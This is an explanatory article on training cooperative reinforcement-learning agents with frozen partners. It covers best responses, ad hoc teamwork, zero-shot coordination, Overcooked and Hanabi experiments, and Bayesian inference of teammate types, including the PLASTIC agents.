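# Training Agents to Cooperate with Fixed Partners They Cannot Change

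## What does it mean to train with a partner that cannot change?

Training with a fixed partner teaches an artificial agent, called the learner, to cooperate with a teammate that training does not change. The two play a game together many thousands of times, and the learner adjusts its behaviour until the pair scores well. The teammate may be a hand-written program, a neural network that has finished its own training, a model that copies recorded human play, or a simulated user. Researchers who want agents that suit people have a particular reason to train this way, because they cannot retrain the person who will work beside the agent.

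Training with a partner that cannot change is like joining a kitchen where the only other cook will not alter a single habit. That cook always goes clockwise around the stove and always stacks clean plates by the sink. Arguing doesn't change either habit, so after a few weeks of collisions the newcomer goes clockwise too and reaches for plates by the sink without looking. The kitchen now runs smoothly, but only the newcomer has adjusted. The newcomer may have learned a general skill for fitting in with other cooks, or only these two habits, which would cause problems in a kitchen that works differently.

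Each cook follows a *policy*, which in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The kitchen is a *common-payoff game*, a game in which all players receive the same reward, so neither cook can gain from the other's loss. The newcomer has moved towards a *best response*, the policy that earns the learner the most reward with a given partner or pool of partners. If J(π, π_p) is the expected total reward when the learner plays π and the partner plays π_p, the best response is the π that maximizes J with π_p held fixed.

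How much a best response scores depends heavily on the partner. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates this with a small common-payoff game in which two players each choose one of three actions. They get 10 points if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 4 if both choose C. They lose 20 if one chooses A and the other B, and any other combination scores 0. If the partner always plays A, the best response is A, for 10 points. If the partner always plays B, the best response is B, for only 6 points, because switching to A alone would lose 20. Against a partner that picks at random, A averages −3.33 points, B −4.67 and C 1.33, so the best response is C, the safe choice. The learner responds optimally in all three cases, but the method can't move the pair to a better arrangement because it doesn't change the partner.

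A *convention* is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, such as driving on the left or driving on the right, and it works only if both partners use it. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly for every equilibrium, meaning every pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other, so the inferior B-with-B arrangement also counts. *Self-play* means training an agent with copies of itself, and also the score it gets with such a copy. *Cross-play* is the score when agents from separate training runs are paired. An agent with high self-play and low cross-play scores has usually learned conventions that the other agents do not share.

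### The partner as part of the environment

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes one agent and an environment. The environment is in some state s, the agent acts, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and on the action. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process, and it has no room for a second decision-maker. Freezing the partner gets around the difficulty. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability of reaching s′ when the learner takes action a and the partner takes action b. The learner does not choose b. But if the partner's policy π_p never changes, the chance of each b in state s never changes either, and one can simply average over it:

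T_p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_p(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The left-hand side no longer contains the partner's action, so it is a transition rule that depends only on s and a. Averaging the shared reward in the same way gives a reward for taking action a in state s.

Suppose a doorway admits one cook at a time, and if both step forward, they bump and stay where they are. The older cook follows a fixed policy π_p, stepping forward 70% of the time and waiting otherwise. If the learner steps forward, T_p gives it a 0.3 probability of getting through and a 0.7 probability of a bump. The probabilities would be the same if the learner were alone and the door stuck 70% of the time. The learner doesn't need to know π_p or calculate these probabilities, because it can learn by trying the door often enough.

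The reduction is exact. Garrido-Merchán proves that the optimal policy of the resulting single-agent process is a best response to the frozen partner, so the full range of single-agent methods applies. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used this reduction in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, where they put a model of human play inside their game and treated its choice of action "as part of the dynamics". The proof requires a fixed partner. If both sides learn at once, T_p changes from one game to the next, and the convergence guarantees of standard algorithms no longer apply. Garrido-Merchán therefore points out that treating the other agents as part of the environment does not justify running single-agent algorithms on several agents simultaneously, although this justification is common.

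A second caution is that nobody can compute a best response exactly in games of any size, so researchers approximate it by training an agent. "Best response" in an experimental paper therefore tends to mean the best policy that training found. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for agents that must work with unfamiliar teammates, estimated the best response to most of its test teammates by training a separate agent with each one. Agents trained with a varied set of other partners sometimes scored higher with a test teammate than the estimated best response did. *JaxAHT*'s explanation is that a single teammate can be hard to learn from, while what agents learn from varied partners carries over to new ones.

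### Frozen partners that react

Some frozen partners repeat the same action whatever happens, but others respond to what the other player does, using a rule that never changes. Tit-for-tat, the well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

A partner like this remembers at least one move, and the formula above works only if the state includes that memory. For tit-for-tat, Garrido-Merchán defines the state as the partner's next move, which is the same as the learner's last move, so there are two states and two actions. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0, so this is no longer a common-payoff game. If the learner discounts each later round by a factor of 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5, but alternating between defection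 and cooperation is worth 7.81 and is the best response. With a discount factor of 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and alternation 13.9. The partner is the same in both cases, but the learner's best response changes from alternation to steady cooperation when its discount factor rises above two thirds.

For a partner with a richer memory m, the learner's problem has the pair (s, m) as its state:

T_p(s′, m′ | s, m, a) = Σ_b π_p(b | s, m) · T(s′ | s, a, b) · η(m′ | m, a, b, s′)

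where η gives the probability that the partner's memory moves from m to m′ after that step. You, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP*, derive a fuller version for players who each see only part of the world. They give every partner a finite set of internal nodes in place of a complete record of what it has observed, and the saving is large. A partner that receives one of two signals at each step has more than a million possible records after twenty steps, whereas a partner with five nodes never has more than five memories. If the learner cannot see m, it faces a partially observable problem and has to infer from the partner's conduct what the partner currently remembers.

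You et al. use freezing differently. Their algorithm freezes all agents but one, finds that agent's best response, and repeats this for each agent in turn until none can improve alone. The result is an equilibrium, but it may be a poor one. For example, two agents that start at B in the three-action game would stay there.

A recurrent neural network carries information from one moment to the next, so even with frozen weights it can treat a helpful teammate differently from an obstructive one. Biswas and colleagues first train partner agents against several hand-designed policies, so that each partner agent has to work out which policy it is facing and adjust. They then freeze the partner agents and train the final agent with them. These partners are fixed in the mathematical sense, but they still adapt to the learner during play.

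The learner usually practises with a *partner pool*, a set of frozen partners from which training draws one for each game. The transition rule then depends on which partner was drawn, and the learner is not told. Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter (2023), in *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning*, identify the hidden information as the state of the world, the partner's policy, and the partner's own history of observations and actions. *RecBayes* (2025) describes a similar setup with one model per team and task. Each model's transition probabilities cover both the world and the team's behaviour, and the agent does not know which model it is in. If partner k appears with probability ρ(k), the learner seeks the policy π that maximises Σ_k ρ(k) · J(π, π_k).

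That target is an average, so it can hide failures with particular partners. Suppose seven in ten cooks in the pool stack plates by the sink and three in ten by the stove, and a wrong guess is equally bad either way. A learner with no memory does best by always walking to the sink, which is wrong for three cooks in ten, while a learner that remembers where the first plate went can get every later plate right. The pool alone therefore does not determine whether the learner adapts to the individual. Biswas and colleagues warn that agents trained this way may do tolerably with every partner without reasoning about which one they have, or may ignore the partner altogether. How a learner can infer its teammate's type is a separate research subject.

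### Ad hoc teamwork and its neighbours

The research field closest to this problem is *ad hoc teamwork*, which studies how to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination or control over them. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a benchmark paper that extends the problem to language-model agents, traces it to 2005 work by Bowling and McCracken. The best-known statement of the problem is *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), in which Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged other researchers to build an agent that could collaborate efficiently and robustly with teammates it had never met, on tasks to which every member could contribute. Their opening example is a cycling accident in a foreign park. Several strangers run to help, but they don't all speak the same language, and nobody knows who has a phone or first aid training. The software counterpart is a new program that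 must work with old ones that nobody can change any more.

The challenge came with a test that uses team scores to compare two individual agents. The evaluator samples a task, assembles a team that can do it to some minimum standard, and removes one member at random. Each of the two agents then fills the gap in turn. The evaluator repeats this process and adds up the team scores for each agent. The agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate, but only for that set of tasks and possible colleagues.

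Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, reduce the problem to three assumptions:

- No prior coordination. The agents cannot agree on roles or train together beforehand, though the learner may know something about its teammates from other sources.
- No control over teammates. The learner cannot rewrite their policies or their communication protocols.
- A common objective. Teammates may have further goals of their own, provided these do not conflict with the shared task.

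An agent that cannot change its partner's rule can still influence what the partner does. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of flocking, where each bird-like agent follows a fixed rule for responding to its neighbours, so a newcomer can steer the flock by moving. Stone and colleagues describe two agents that take turns pulling the arms of a slot machine and share the winnings. One knows what each of the three arms pays on average. Its teammate doesn't, cannot reach the best arm, and always pulls whichever available arm has paid best so far. The knowledgeable agent cannot improve this rule, because the teammate "is what it is". It can take the best arm for itself, or pull a worse one so that its teammate sees the result and chooses better later. An agent can therefore teach a partner that follows a fixed rule, as long as the rule uses evidence.

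Ad hoc teamwork makes assumptions about deployment, when the agent must work with whatever teammates it meets, and they may well be learning too. The designer chooses whether to freeze partners during training. In the formulation that *JaxAHT* adopts, the designer builds a set of training teammates, trains the agent with them, and then measures its average score with held-out teammates. To keep weak teammates from lowering the average, the designer divides each score by an estimate of the best score any agent could reach with that teammate.

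In *zero-shot coordination*, agents trained separately must cooperate at their first meeting, with no record of each other's behaviour to learn from and no time to adjust. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of several firms that build self-driving cars separately and can agree on a training method but not on the strategies it produces. The designer may assume that the partner has also been prepared to meet a stranger, whereas an ad hoc teammate may not have been. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards, while Hu and colleagues treat the two as neighbouring problems. Their distinction matters more for judging a training method, because a method can rely on the assumption that every partner was trained with it too, which is false when the partner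 is a person.

In human-AI coordination, the partner is a person. Joint training is again usually impossible, but recordings of people playing often exist, and a designer can use them to build a model of people by *behaviour cloning*, supervised learning that copies the actions people took. Hu and colleagues observe that anyone who could predict people accurately would only have to compute a best response to the predictions. Fixed-partner training applies this idea, although its predictions are far from accurate.

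### The test games

Most of the evidence comes from two large games, both of which were still standard in *JaxAHT*'s benchmark in September 2026. A third, smaller game serves for arguments short enough to work out by hand.

Carroll and colleagues adapted the video game *Overcooked* for research. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. At each timestep, each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving hatch, which earns the team 20 points. In the experiments, a game lasts 400 timesteps. Each of the five layouts poses a different problem. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks keep colliding. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to some of the work than the other is, so the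 team does better if they divide the tasks sensibly. Coordination Ring is a loop that the cooks must travel around without blocking each other. Forced Coordination puts them in separate areas where neither can finish a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them around it, but not every player thinks of doing this.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or rank and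 points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. This uses one of the team's eight information tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives. A perfect game scores 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, but much of the research, including that of Hu and colleagues, lets the team keep the points it had, so average scores from different papers are not always comparable.

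Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams make up the difference by inferring more from a hint than it states. If a player points out a teammate's one red card early in the game, the teammate may conclude that it is the red 1 and play it, since there was little other reason to mention it. A stranger could follow that reasoning. But a pair of agents could just as well settle on "red" as a signal to play the newest card, whatever its colour, and a new partner would have no way to work that out from the hint.

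The *lever game*, from Hu and colleagues, is a minimal example of the same difficulty. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth; otherwise they score nothing. The nine better levers have no labels or positions that two strangers could use to choose the same one.

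## Why do agents trained with copies of themselves fail with strangers?

Self-play has produced superhuman agents in chess, Go and poker without any human opponents in training. Agents trained this way cope well with unfamiliar rivals but often cope badly with unfamiliar teammates. Carroll and colleagues attribute the difference to the effect of the other player's mistakes, which help an agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one.

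### Who pays for a mistake

In two small game trees, an artificial agent chooses left or right and a person then does the same. The competitive tree is a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent assumes that the person will always make the reply that hurts it most, so it goes right, where it expects 3. If the person makes a mistake and takes the other branch, the agent gets 7. The cooperative tree is a common-payoff game, where both players get the same score. The agent goes left because a good partner would then get them both 8. If the person makes a mistake here, both get 1, the worst outcome available.

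The competitive agent does no worse when it is wrong about its opponent, and this holds for two-player zero-sum games in general. Each such game has a value v, and an optimal policy earns at least v on average against any opponent. When self-play converges in one of these games, it finds an optimal policy. Separate training runs may find different ones, but each still earns at least v on average against the others. In common-payoff games, a high score J(π, π) with a copy doesn't guarantee any minimum for J(π, σ), the score with another partner σ. In Garrido-Merchán's three-action game, one run might produce an agent that always plays A and another run one that always plays B. They would score 10 and 6 with their own copies and −20 with each other.

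Self-play also tends to leave agents' weaknesses uncorrected in cooperative games. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that an agent in a zero-sum game earns reward by exploiting its copy's weaknesses, which the copy then learns to fix. In a cooperative game, exploiting a partner's weaknesses lowers the shared reward, so both copies learn to avoid them instead of fixing them.

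By 2019, mixed teams of people and AI agents had done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suspected that these teams succeeded because of the agents' individual skill and that coordination with people contributed little, so the results may not be evidence that self-play extends to teamwork.

### Nine equally good levers

Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. In the lever game, suppose an agent pulls lever i with probability p_i. Its copy does the same, so the pair can expect

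Σ_i r_i · p_i²

where r_i is what lever i pays. This sum reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent puts all its probability on any one of the nine better levers, and chance decides which. Early in training, each lever has a probability of about one in ten. If the copy happens to pull lever 4 slightly more often than the rest, say 11% of the time, lever 4 earns 0.11 on average and every other lever earns less. The agent therefore pulls it more often too, and the imbalance grows until both always pull lever 4. Another run, with different random numbers, ends at lever 7.

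Two agents from separate runs match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. If both had pulled the odd tenth lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time. Self-play agents don't learn to choose that lever because a pair of copies can score 1.0 by both pulling the same one of the other nine. When Hu and colleagues ran this experiment, the self-play agents scored 1.0 with themselves and failed completely with agents from other runs.

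The odd lever gives a reward only if both players pick it. Self-play agents never pick it, so an agent that does gets nothing when paired with one. A learner trained with frozen self-play agents spread evenly over the other nine levers would therefore have no reason to choose the odd lever, and would get an average reward of only 0.11.

Mismatched partners in the lever game only miss a point, but in other games they can lose points. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two players score 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and −2 if they choose one each. A third action guarantees 1 whatever the partner does. Self-play settles on the first or second action, so about half of all separately trained pairs clash, and the average score across a large population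 is 0. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a similar example with robots on a road. Each pair trained by self-play settles at random on swerving left or swerving right, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

### Clashing conventions and unfamiliar states

The agents in these games met every possible situation in training, and they fail with strangers because they learned different responses. An agent can also fail because a stranger leads it into a situation that never came up in training. Two guessing games show the difference. In both, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one scores −10.

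In the signalling version, which Forkel and colleagues analyse, Alice can send Bob "on" or "off", and neither signal means anything by itself. One self-play pair learns that "on" means cat, another that it means dog, and each pair scores 10. If the two Bobs swap partners, both new pairs score −10. Each Bob has already seen both signals many times, so more practice with his own Alice would not help him. Alice can also give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, which would reliably score 7 with any partner who trusts what he sees. A self-play pair has no reason to do this because it already scores 10 by signalling.

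Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, changed the rules so that the pair needs no convention. In their Button Game, Alice presses one of N buttons, and button a lights bulb 2a if the pet is a cat or bulb 2a + 1 if it is a dog. Even bulbs therefore mean cat and odd bulbs mean dog, whichever button Alice presses. The researchers trained ten pairs by self-play, and the agents still failed when they exchanged partners. If Bob's Alice always presses button 3, he sees only bulbs 6 and 7. An Alice who prefers button 5 lights bulb 10 or 11, and Bob has learned nothing about either.

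They then trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob saw every bulb during training and got a perfect score with every Alice. The random Alice was a frozen partner and a poor model of how anyone plays, but in this game the variety of her button presses was enough to train Bob.

In both games, agents score high in self-play and low in cross-play, so a researcher can't tell from the scores alone whether the agents' conventions clash or the agents lack experience. Gessler and colleagues mention a third possibility, that some training runs turn out badly. To separate the first two causes, a researcher has to give agents the missing experience without letting them agree on anything.

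### The test on the five Overcooked layouts

Gessler and colleagues did this in Overcooked. For each of the five original layouts, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. They trained ten more for the same number of timesteps but changed where games began. In each of ten rounds, they had these agents play with one another and saved every tenth state. Each agent then trained with its own copy again, starting every game from a randomly chosen saved state. The cooks and onions could be in places where the agent's own play would never have put them. Different agents never trained together, so they could not develop a shared convention.

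The researchers then tried every pairing within each group of ten, for 500 games per pairing. The average scores were:

| Layout | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Added starting states: self-play | Added starting states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
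| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary agents already scored as well with strangers as with their copies. Gessler and colleagues think this is because few strategies score highly there, so agents seldom encounter unexpected behavior from their partners. On the other three layouts, ordinary agents' scores with strangers varied widely around the average. Some pairs did as well as an agent with its copy, while others barely delivered a soup. When training included the added starting states, no pair failed completely.

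The researchers conclude that poor coverage of states causes most of the gap, which makes the original Overcooked unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The gap almost disappears in Forced Coordination, but 71 of the original 118 points remain in Coordination Ring and 44 of 104 in Counter Circuit, so their claim to have nearly closed it on every layout is too generous. Still, the gap is a slightly unfair measure, because the added states also improved agents' scores with their own copies. In Coordination Ring, some found routes worth around 300 points. In cross-play, agents trained with the added states score 93% of what ordinary agents scored with themselves in Coordination Ring, and 86% in Counter Circuit. Clashing conventions alone can't easily explain a recovery of that size between agents that never practised together.

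A weakness of the design is that the saved states came from games among the same ten agents that later met in the test. Each agent had therefore practised from positions that its future partners had helped to create, and it is unknown how well it would have played with an agent from outside the group. Training from the same set of positions may also have led the ten agents to develop similar habits.

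Conventions matter so little in these kitchens partly because both cooks can see everything. Gessler and colleagues argue that an agent with a full view can work out a good continuation from the current state, however the game got there, so two capable agents fail only if their plans clash immediately. Even some immediate clashes are repairable. Two cooks who meet head-on in Coordination Ring have hundreds of timesteps left, and either can back up if it has learned how, whereas players in the lever game get only one pull. The two causes of failure are therefore hard to separate in Overcooked. A cook that has always gone clockwise with its copy has a convention, and for that reason has never practised meeting someone who comes the other way.

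### What this does to the earlier results

Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that agents trained with a behaviour-cloned model of people worked better with real people, overall, than self-play agents did. Training with the cloned model may have taught the agents something about people. The results with the random Alice also suggest another explanation, which is that a cloned human behaves more erratically than a trained agent and so may help merely by making the learner explore more of the kitchen.

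Carroll and colleagues had thought this explanation unlikely. They pointed out that agents from population-based training had the same trouble with human partners, even though these agents practise with a changing group of other agents and ought to be more robust. Planning agents also did much worse with a simulated person than with copies of themselves, although no state is unfamiliar to them because they calculate what to do from whatever state they are in. But Carroll and colleagues conceded that training on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the loss.

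The evidence from population-based training now looks weak. That method repeatedly replaces the worst agents with modified copies of the best, which may well leave the population with little variety. The evidence from planners is harder to dismiss, although Carroll and colleagues could run them on only two layouts. Their planner assumed that its partner would move with perfect efficiency, but the simulated person was much slower. The planner failed in states it could handle because it wrongly predicted what its partner would do next. Training from more starting states doesn't fix this, because the agent still practises with a partner that acts exactly as it does.

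Gessler and colleagues have therefore made state coverage a serious rival explanation, which has to be ruled out before crediting human data with better scores on these layouts. They haven't shown that it explains the results with people, because their test paired agents with other agents, and there is good reason to doubt that agents can stand in for people. Ordinary self-play agents had almost no gap in Cramped Room. But when the same researchers played that layout themselves with the agents from Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration, the agents failed once plates were left on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly put down an onion and picked it up again. The demonstration included agents trained with the human model, so that training had not made them robust either.

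Lauffer and colleagues found a larger failure on the same layout by training a partner to lower the score of an already trained self-play agent. To rule out sabotage, they required the partner's policy to be a best response to some possible partner. The agent scored 240 with its own copy but 4.6 with this partner, which simply walked counterclockwise when the agent relied on both cooks going clockwise. The cross-play scores in Cramped Room may therefore be near-perfect only because separate runs learn the same habits. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats high cross-play scores between runs of one method as necessary but not sufficient for coordination with strangers.

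The measured gap also depends on how researchers train the agents. A setting called the entropy coefficient controls how strongly training rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. In Forced Coordination, Lauffer and colleagues' self-play agents trained with a high coefficient tended to work well with one another but could not work with those trained with a lower one. Forkel and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 in two-player Hanabi and had each agent take its most likely action after training. The average cross-play score rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score stayed at about 24.5. More randomness in training exposes agents to more states and also pushes separate runs towards the same policy, so this result isn't evidence for one cause over the other.

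Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent on arbitrary layouts, so that it would meet a much wider variety of states and perhaps have to learn more general ways of coordinating. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a limit to that approach in a simple foraging task with two goals, where two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same goal and stay there. Self-play agents that had trained with many placements of the goals handled new placements well, but their scores dropped with unfamiliar partners. Training with many placements doesn't teach an agent which of two equally good goals a stranger will choose.

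They saw a similar split among self-play agents trained on many Overcooked layouts. In Counter Circuit, when a cook stands below the right-hand pot, holding an onion and facing left, some agents tend to keep going left and others tend to turn to the pot. Zhang and colleagues froze a population of such agents and trained a new learner with it, again across many layouts. In games with 73 people on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, this learner scored higher than an agent trained across layouts by self-play alone. The varied partners may explain the higher score, but the learner was also trained to predict the next state of the game, and the comparison with people doesn't separate the two effects.

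### Hiding the recipe

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 so that familiarity with states would no longer be enough. Each cook sees only the part of the kitchen within a set distance. The game has several ingredients and recipes, and an indicator shows the current recipe only to nearby cooks. The game picks the recipe at random and can also randomise where the cooks start and which way they face.

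Hiding information would achieve little without the randomness. If every game began the same way and nothing unpredictable happened, a pair of agents could memorise one sequence of moves and repeat it without looking at anything. When the recipe changes from game to game, the cook who can see it has to communicate it to the other.

In one group of layouts, one cook sees the recipe and the other prepares the soup. The informed cook can press a button that shows its partner the recipe but loses points, or it can invent a signal that loses none. Self-play agents invent a signal, for example by putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. As in the guessing game with "on" and "off", a partner from another training run hasn't learned the code, so the pair may stall or repeatedly deliver the wrong soup. On most of the new layouts, agents that had practised from added starting states still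 did far worse with one another than with their own copies. By November 2026, however, Chirra and colleagues had used language models to write policies as code, and these policies scored much higher in cross-play on all six new layouts.

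## How can an agent tell what kind of teammate it has?

An agent that has practised several ways of cooperating still has to work out, during the game, which one suits its current teammate. In a common approach to ad hoc teamwork, the agent starts with a library of *types*, each a complete policy that a teammate might follow. It compares what the teammate does with what each type would do, then acts to suit the types that fit best.

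Mirsky and colleagues list three sources for the library. Experts can write the types by hand, a program can learn them from recordings of past teammates, or reinforcement learning can produce them inside the game, which raises the separate problem of making them varied enough. The learner gives each type k a weight w(k), usually the same for all types at the start. When the teammate takes action b in state s, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

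w_new(k) = w(k) · π_k(b | s) / Σ_j w(j) · π_j(b | s)

Each teammate type's weight grows or shrinks according to how likely that type was to take the observed action, and dividing the weights by their sum makes them add up to 1 again.

The learner can then choose an action by planning, which means simulating the rest of the game with teammates who follow the likelier types, or by using a best response it learned in advance for each type. Planning handles a new mixture of teammates better because it can treat each one separately, but stored responses are more practical when the game is too large to simulate. A planner can also find moves that steer a teammate. *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) studies such moves.

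Suppose two cooks, a learner and its partner, choose jobs simultaneously in each round. They earn 10 points if one fetches onions and the other washes plates, and nothing if both do the same job. The learner can also stand by the pot and do whatever is missing, which is slower and always earns 6. Its library contains two partner types. Type A fetches onions with probability 0.8, and type B with probability 0.3. If the learner assigns the two types equal probability, it expects its partner to fetch onions 55% of the time. Washing plates would then earn 5.5 points on average, so the learner stands by the pot for 6.

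Now the partner fetches onions three times in a row. Type A had a 0.512 chance of doing that and type B a 0.027 chance, so the weight on A rises to 95%. Washing plates is now worth about 7.75 points, and the learner switches to it. If the partner really is type A, the pair earns 8 points a round on average instead of 6.

### A partner who is not in the library

Suppose instead that the real partner fetches onions half the time, which matches neither type. Each fetch multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.67, and each round without a fetch multiplies the odds of B over A by 3.5, so equal numbers of each favour B. After 30 typical rounds, 15 with a fetch and 15 without, the learner puts 98% of its weight on B. It therefore expects its partner to fetch only 31% of the time and starts fetching onions itself. It expects 6.9 points a round and gets 5. It would have scored more by staying by the pot,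 as it did before it had observed anything.

The learner can also become wrongly confident that its partner is type A. About one time in ten, this partner will fetch onions in 19 or more of the 30 rounds, and the learner will be at least 99% sure.

Bayes' rule only compares the types with one another, and the weights add up to 1 even if every type fits badly. A separate test of fit would expose the problem here, because a type B partner would fetch 15 or more times in 30 less than 2% of the time, and a type A partner would almost never fetch as few as 15 times.

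Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Making Friends on the Fly*, worried about a more drastic failure. If a type gives an action zero probability, a single such action eliminates it for good, however well it predicted everything else, while a type that predicts almost at random survives. They therefore used a gentler rule called polynomial weights:

w_new(k) ∝ w(k) · (1 − η · (1 − π_k(b | s))), with η no greater than 0.5

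One surprising action can now cut a weight by at most half before rescaling. In the kitchen, with η at 0.5, three fetches raise type A to 73%, still enough to send the learner to the plates. After thirty typical rounds with the half-and-half partner, type B is at only 59%, and the learner correctly stays by the pot.

The gentler rule can settle on the wrong type when a partner acts at random, even if the library contains the true type, although Barrett and colleagues state that it is guaranteed to find the true type in that case. For example, a partner might fetch 60% of the time, while the library contains that exact type and another that always fetches. The penalty, 1 − π_k, averages 0.48 for the correct type and 0.40 for the wrong one, so with η at 0.1, the learner becomes convinced that its partner always fetches. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of that type would drop to zero the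 first time the partner did something else.

### PLASTIC

Barrett and colleagues built two agents on this rule and named them PLASTIC. One, PLASTIC-Model, stores models of teammates and uses them to plan. The team tested this agent in a pursuit game, in which four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey on a grid. The score is the number of captures in 500 steps.

In the first test, PLASTIC-Model had the correct model of its teammates and was compared with an agent that copied them. On a 20-by-20 grid, with teammates that kept changing which side of the prey they were heading for, PLASTIC-Model's team made 14.5 captures and the copying agent's team made 2.6. Working well with a team can evidently require behaving very differently from its other members.

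The harder test used 29 teams of predators that computer science students had written for a class without planning for outside teammates. PLASTIC-Model replaced one member of each team. Its library held only four hand-written types, none of which matched the team it joined, but its teams still averaged 13.4 captures, against 10.0 when the replacement was a copy of the student's own predator. Barrett and colleagues then replaced the hand-written types with decision trees learned from watching the other 28 teams for 50,000 steps each. This agent did slightly worse than one whose library also included the current team, but it still did better than a copy of the student's predator, both with these teams and with 12 teams from another year's class.

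So a wrong library can be good enough. Every student had the same assignment, to catch the prey quickly, so a plan that suits one predator closing in on the prey may well suit another. But Barrett and colleagues warn that there is no limit to how bad a plan can be if the teammate models are wrong, and the half-and-half cook is a mild example of this.

PLASTIC-Policy is for games that are too complex to plan in. It was tested in simulated robot soccer, where a few attackers have 50 seconds to score before the defenders take the ball. The agent's teammates came from one of seven teams. Six had played in the 2013 RoboCup, an annual robotics competition, and the seventh was a team whose published code many entrants use as a starting point. The agent first played 100,000 short games with each team, kept records of them, and learned a separate policy for each team. When it joins a team, it searches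 each old team's records for the moment most like the present one, then compares what happened after that moment with what happens now. The agent gives a team more weight when the match is closer, and it plays the policy for the team with the highest weight.

With one teammate, a single policy trained on the data from all seven teams scored in 38% of games. PLASTIC-Policy soon did as well as an agent that was told which team it had joined, and after five games it gave the correct team the highest weight 90% of the time. An agent that tried the seven policies and counted goals needed about 1,750 games just to match the single policy. Watching how teammates move identifies them much faster than waiting for results, because every movement is evidence and goals are rare. With three teammates, PLASTIC-Policy was ahead of both alternatives from the third game on.

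The gains over the single policy were only a few percentage points. The soccer test was easier than the pursuit test in one important way, because the agent had trained with all seven teams, though Barrett and colleagues describe them as previously unknown. The agent had to work out which of these teams it had joined, and the experiment doesn't show how it would have played with a new one.

### Teams that change size

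A separate policy for each team is impractical when teammates come and go, because the number of possible teams grows too fast. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, describe a learner for such teams that has no fixed list of types. A recurrent network follows each agent's behaviour and condenses it into a list of numbers, the *type vector*. From these vectors, a second network predicts what each teammate will do next, and a third estimates how much the learner gains from each agent's action and from each pair of actions. The learner combines the predictions and the estimates to value its own action a:

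Q(s, a) = Q_own(a) + Σ_j Σ_b q_j(b) · Q_pair(a, b; j) + terms that do not depend on a

Here q_j(b) is the predicted probability that teammate j does b, and Q_pair is the estimated gain when the learner does a and teammate j does b. Working in pairs keeps the calculation small. Four teammates with five actions each have 625 joint actions, and each added teammate multiplies that number by five, but the number of pairs of agents grows only with the square of the team's size. The method uses the same networks for every agent and every pair, so it can handle a team of any size.

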